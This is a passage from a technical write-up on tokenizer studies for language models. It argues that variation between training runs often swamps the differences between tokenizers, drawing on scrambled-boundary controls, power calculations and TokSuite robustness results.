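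The study also included models trained with a scrambled control tokenizer, which divides the same words into the same number of parts but takes out the wrong letters, so *sumulat* might become *slat* and *umu*. If correct boundaries matter, models trained with the scrambled version should do worse. They scored 0.06 points higher than models trained with the real one at 0.379 tokens per character and 0.66 points lower at 0.438. The second difference was highly significant across sentences but only a third of the standard deviation between runs. A researcher who ignored the variation between runs would have concluded that correct boundaries improve translation.

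Correct boundaries seemed to help in one test. On a name-finding task, the real tokenizer scored 0.023 higher than the scrambled one on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the standard deviation between runs. The advantage nearly disappeared at the other level.

These models have fewer than 2 million parameters and translate very badly, so their scores may vary more between runs than those of larger models. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, detecting a gain of 1.5 points with 80% power would take about 44 runs per tokenizer. That is feasible here because all 33 runs in the study took less than one hour on a single graphics processor. Training a TokSuite model takes three to five days on eight much faster processors.

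Lesci and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, and each VISTA configuration has a single run. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained one of their models, which uses Llama's tokenizer, twice with new starting values but the text in the same order. They measured the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the questions contain typos, unusual characters or other changes that alter the tokens. The three runs with Llama's tokenizer lost 24%, 26% and 27%, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Models with 13 of the 14 tokenizers lost between 22% and 27%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Most of the differences between tokenizers are therefore hard to distinguish from differences between runs.

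A check on the amount of training text supports the same conclusion. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal numbers of tokens, the one using the tokenizer from Comma, an openly licensed model, lost 22% and the other three lost 26%. When they trained all four on the same text, the losses were between 23% and 25%. They conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness, but Comma's advantage disappeared in this second comparison.

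The exception among the 14 is TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens built only from English text. Its model lost just 17% of its accuracy, well outside the range of the three Llama runs. But this model also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76% compared with 87% for the model with Llama's tokenizer, which lost 26%. TokenMonster's model looks more robust because it started lower, but the two were about equally accurate on the altered questions, at about 63% for TokenMonster's and 64% for Llama's.
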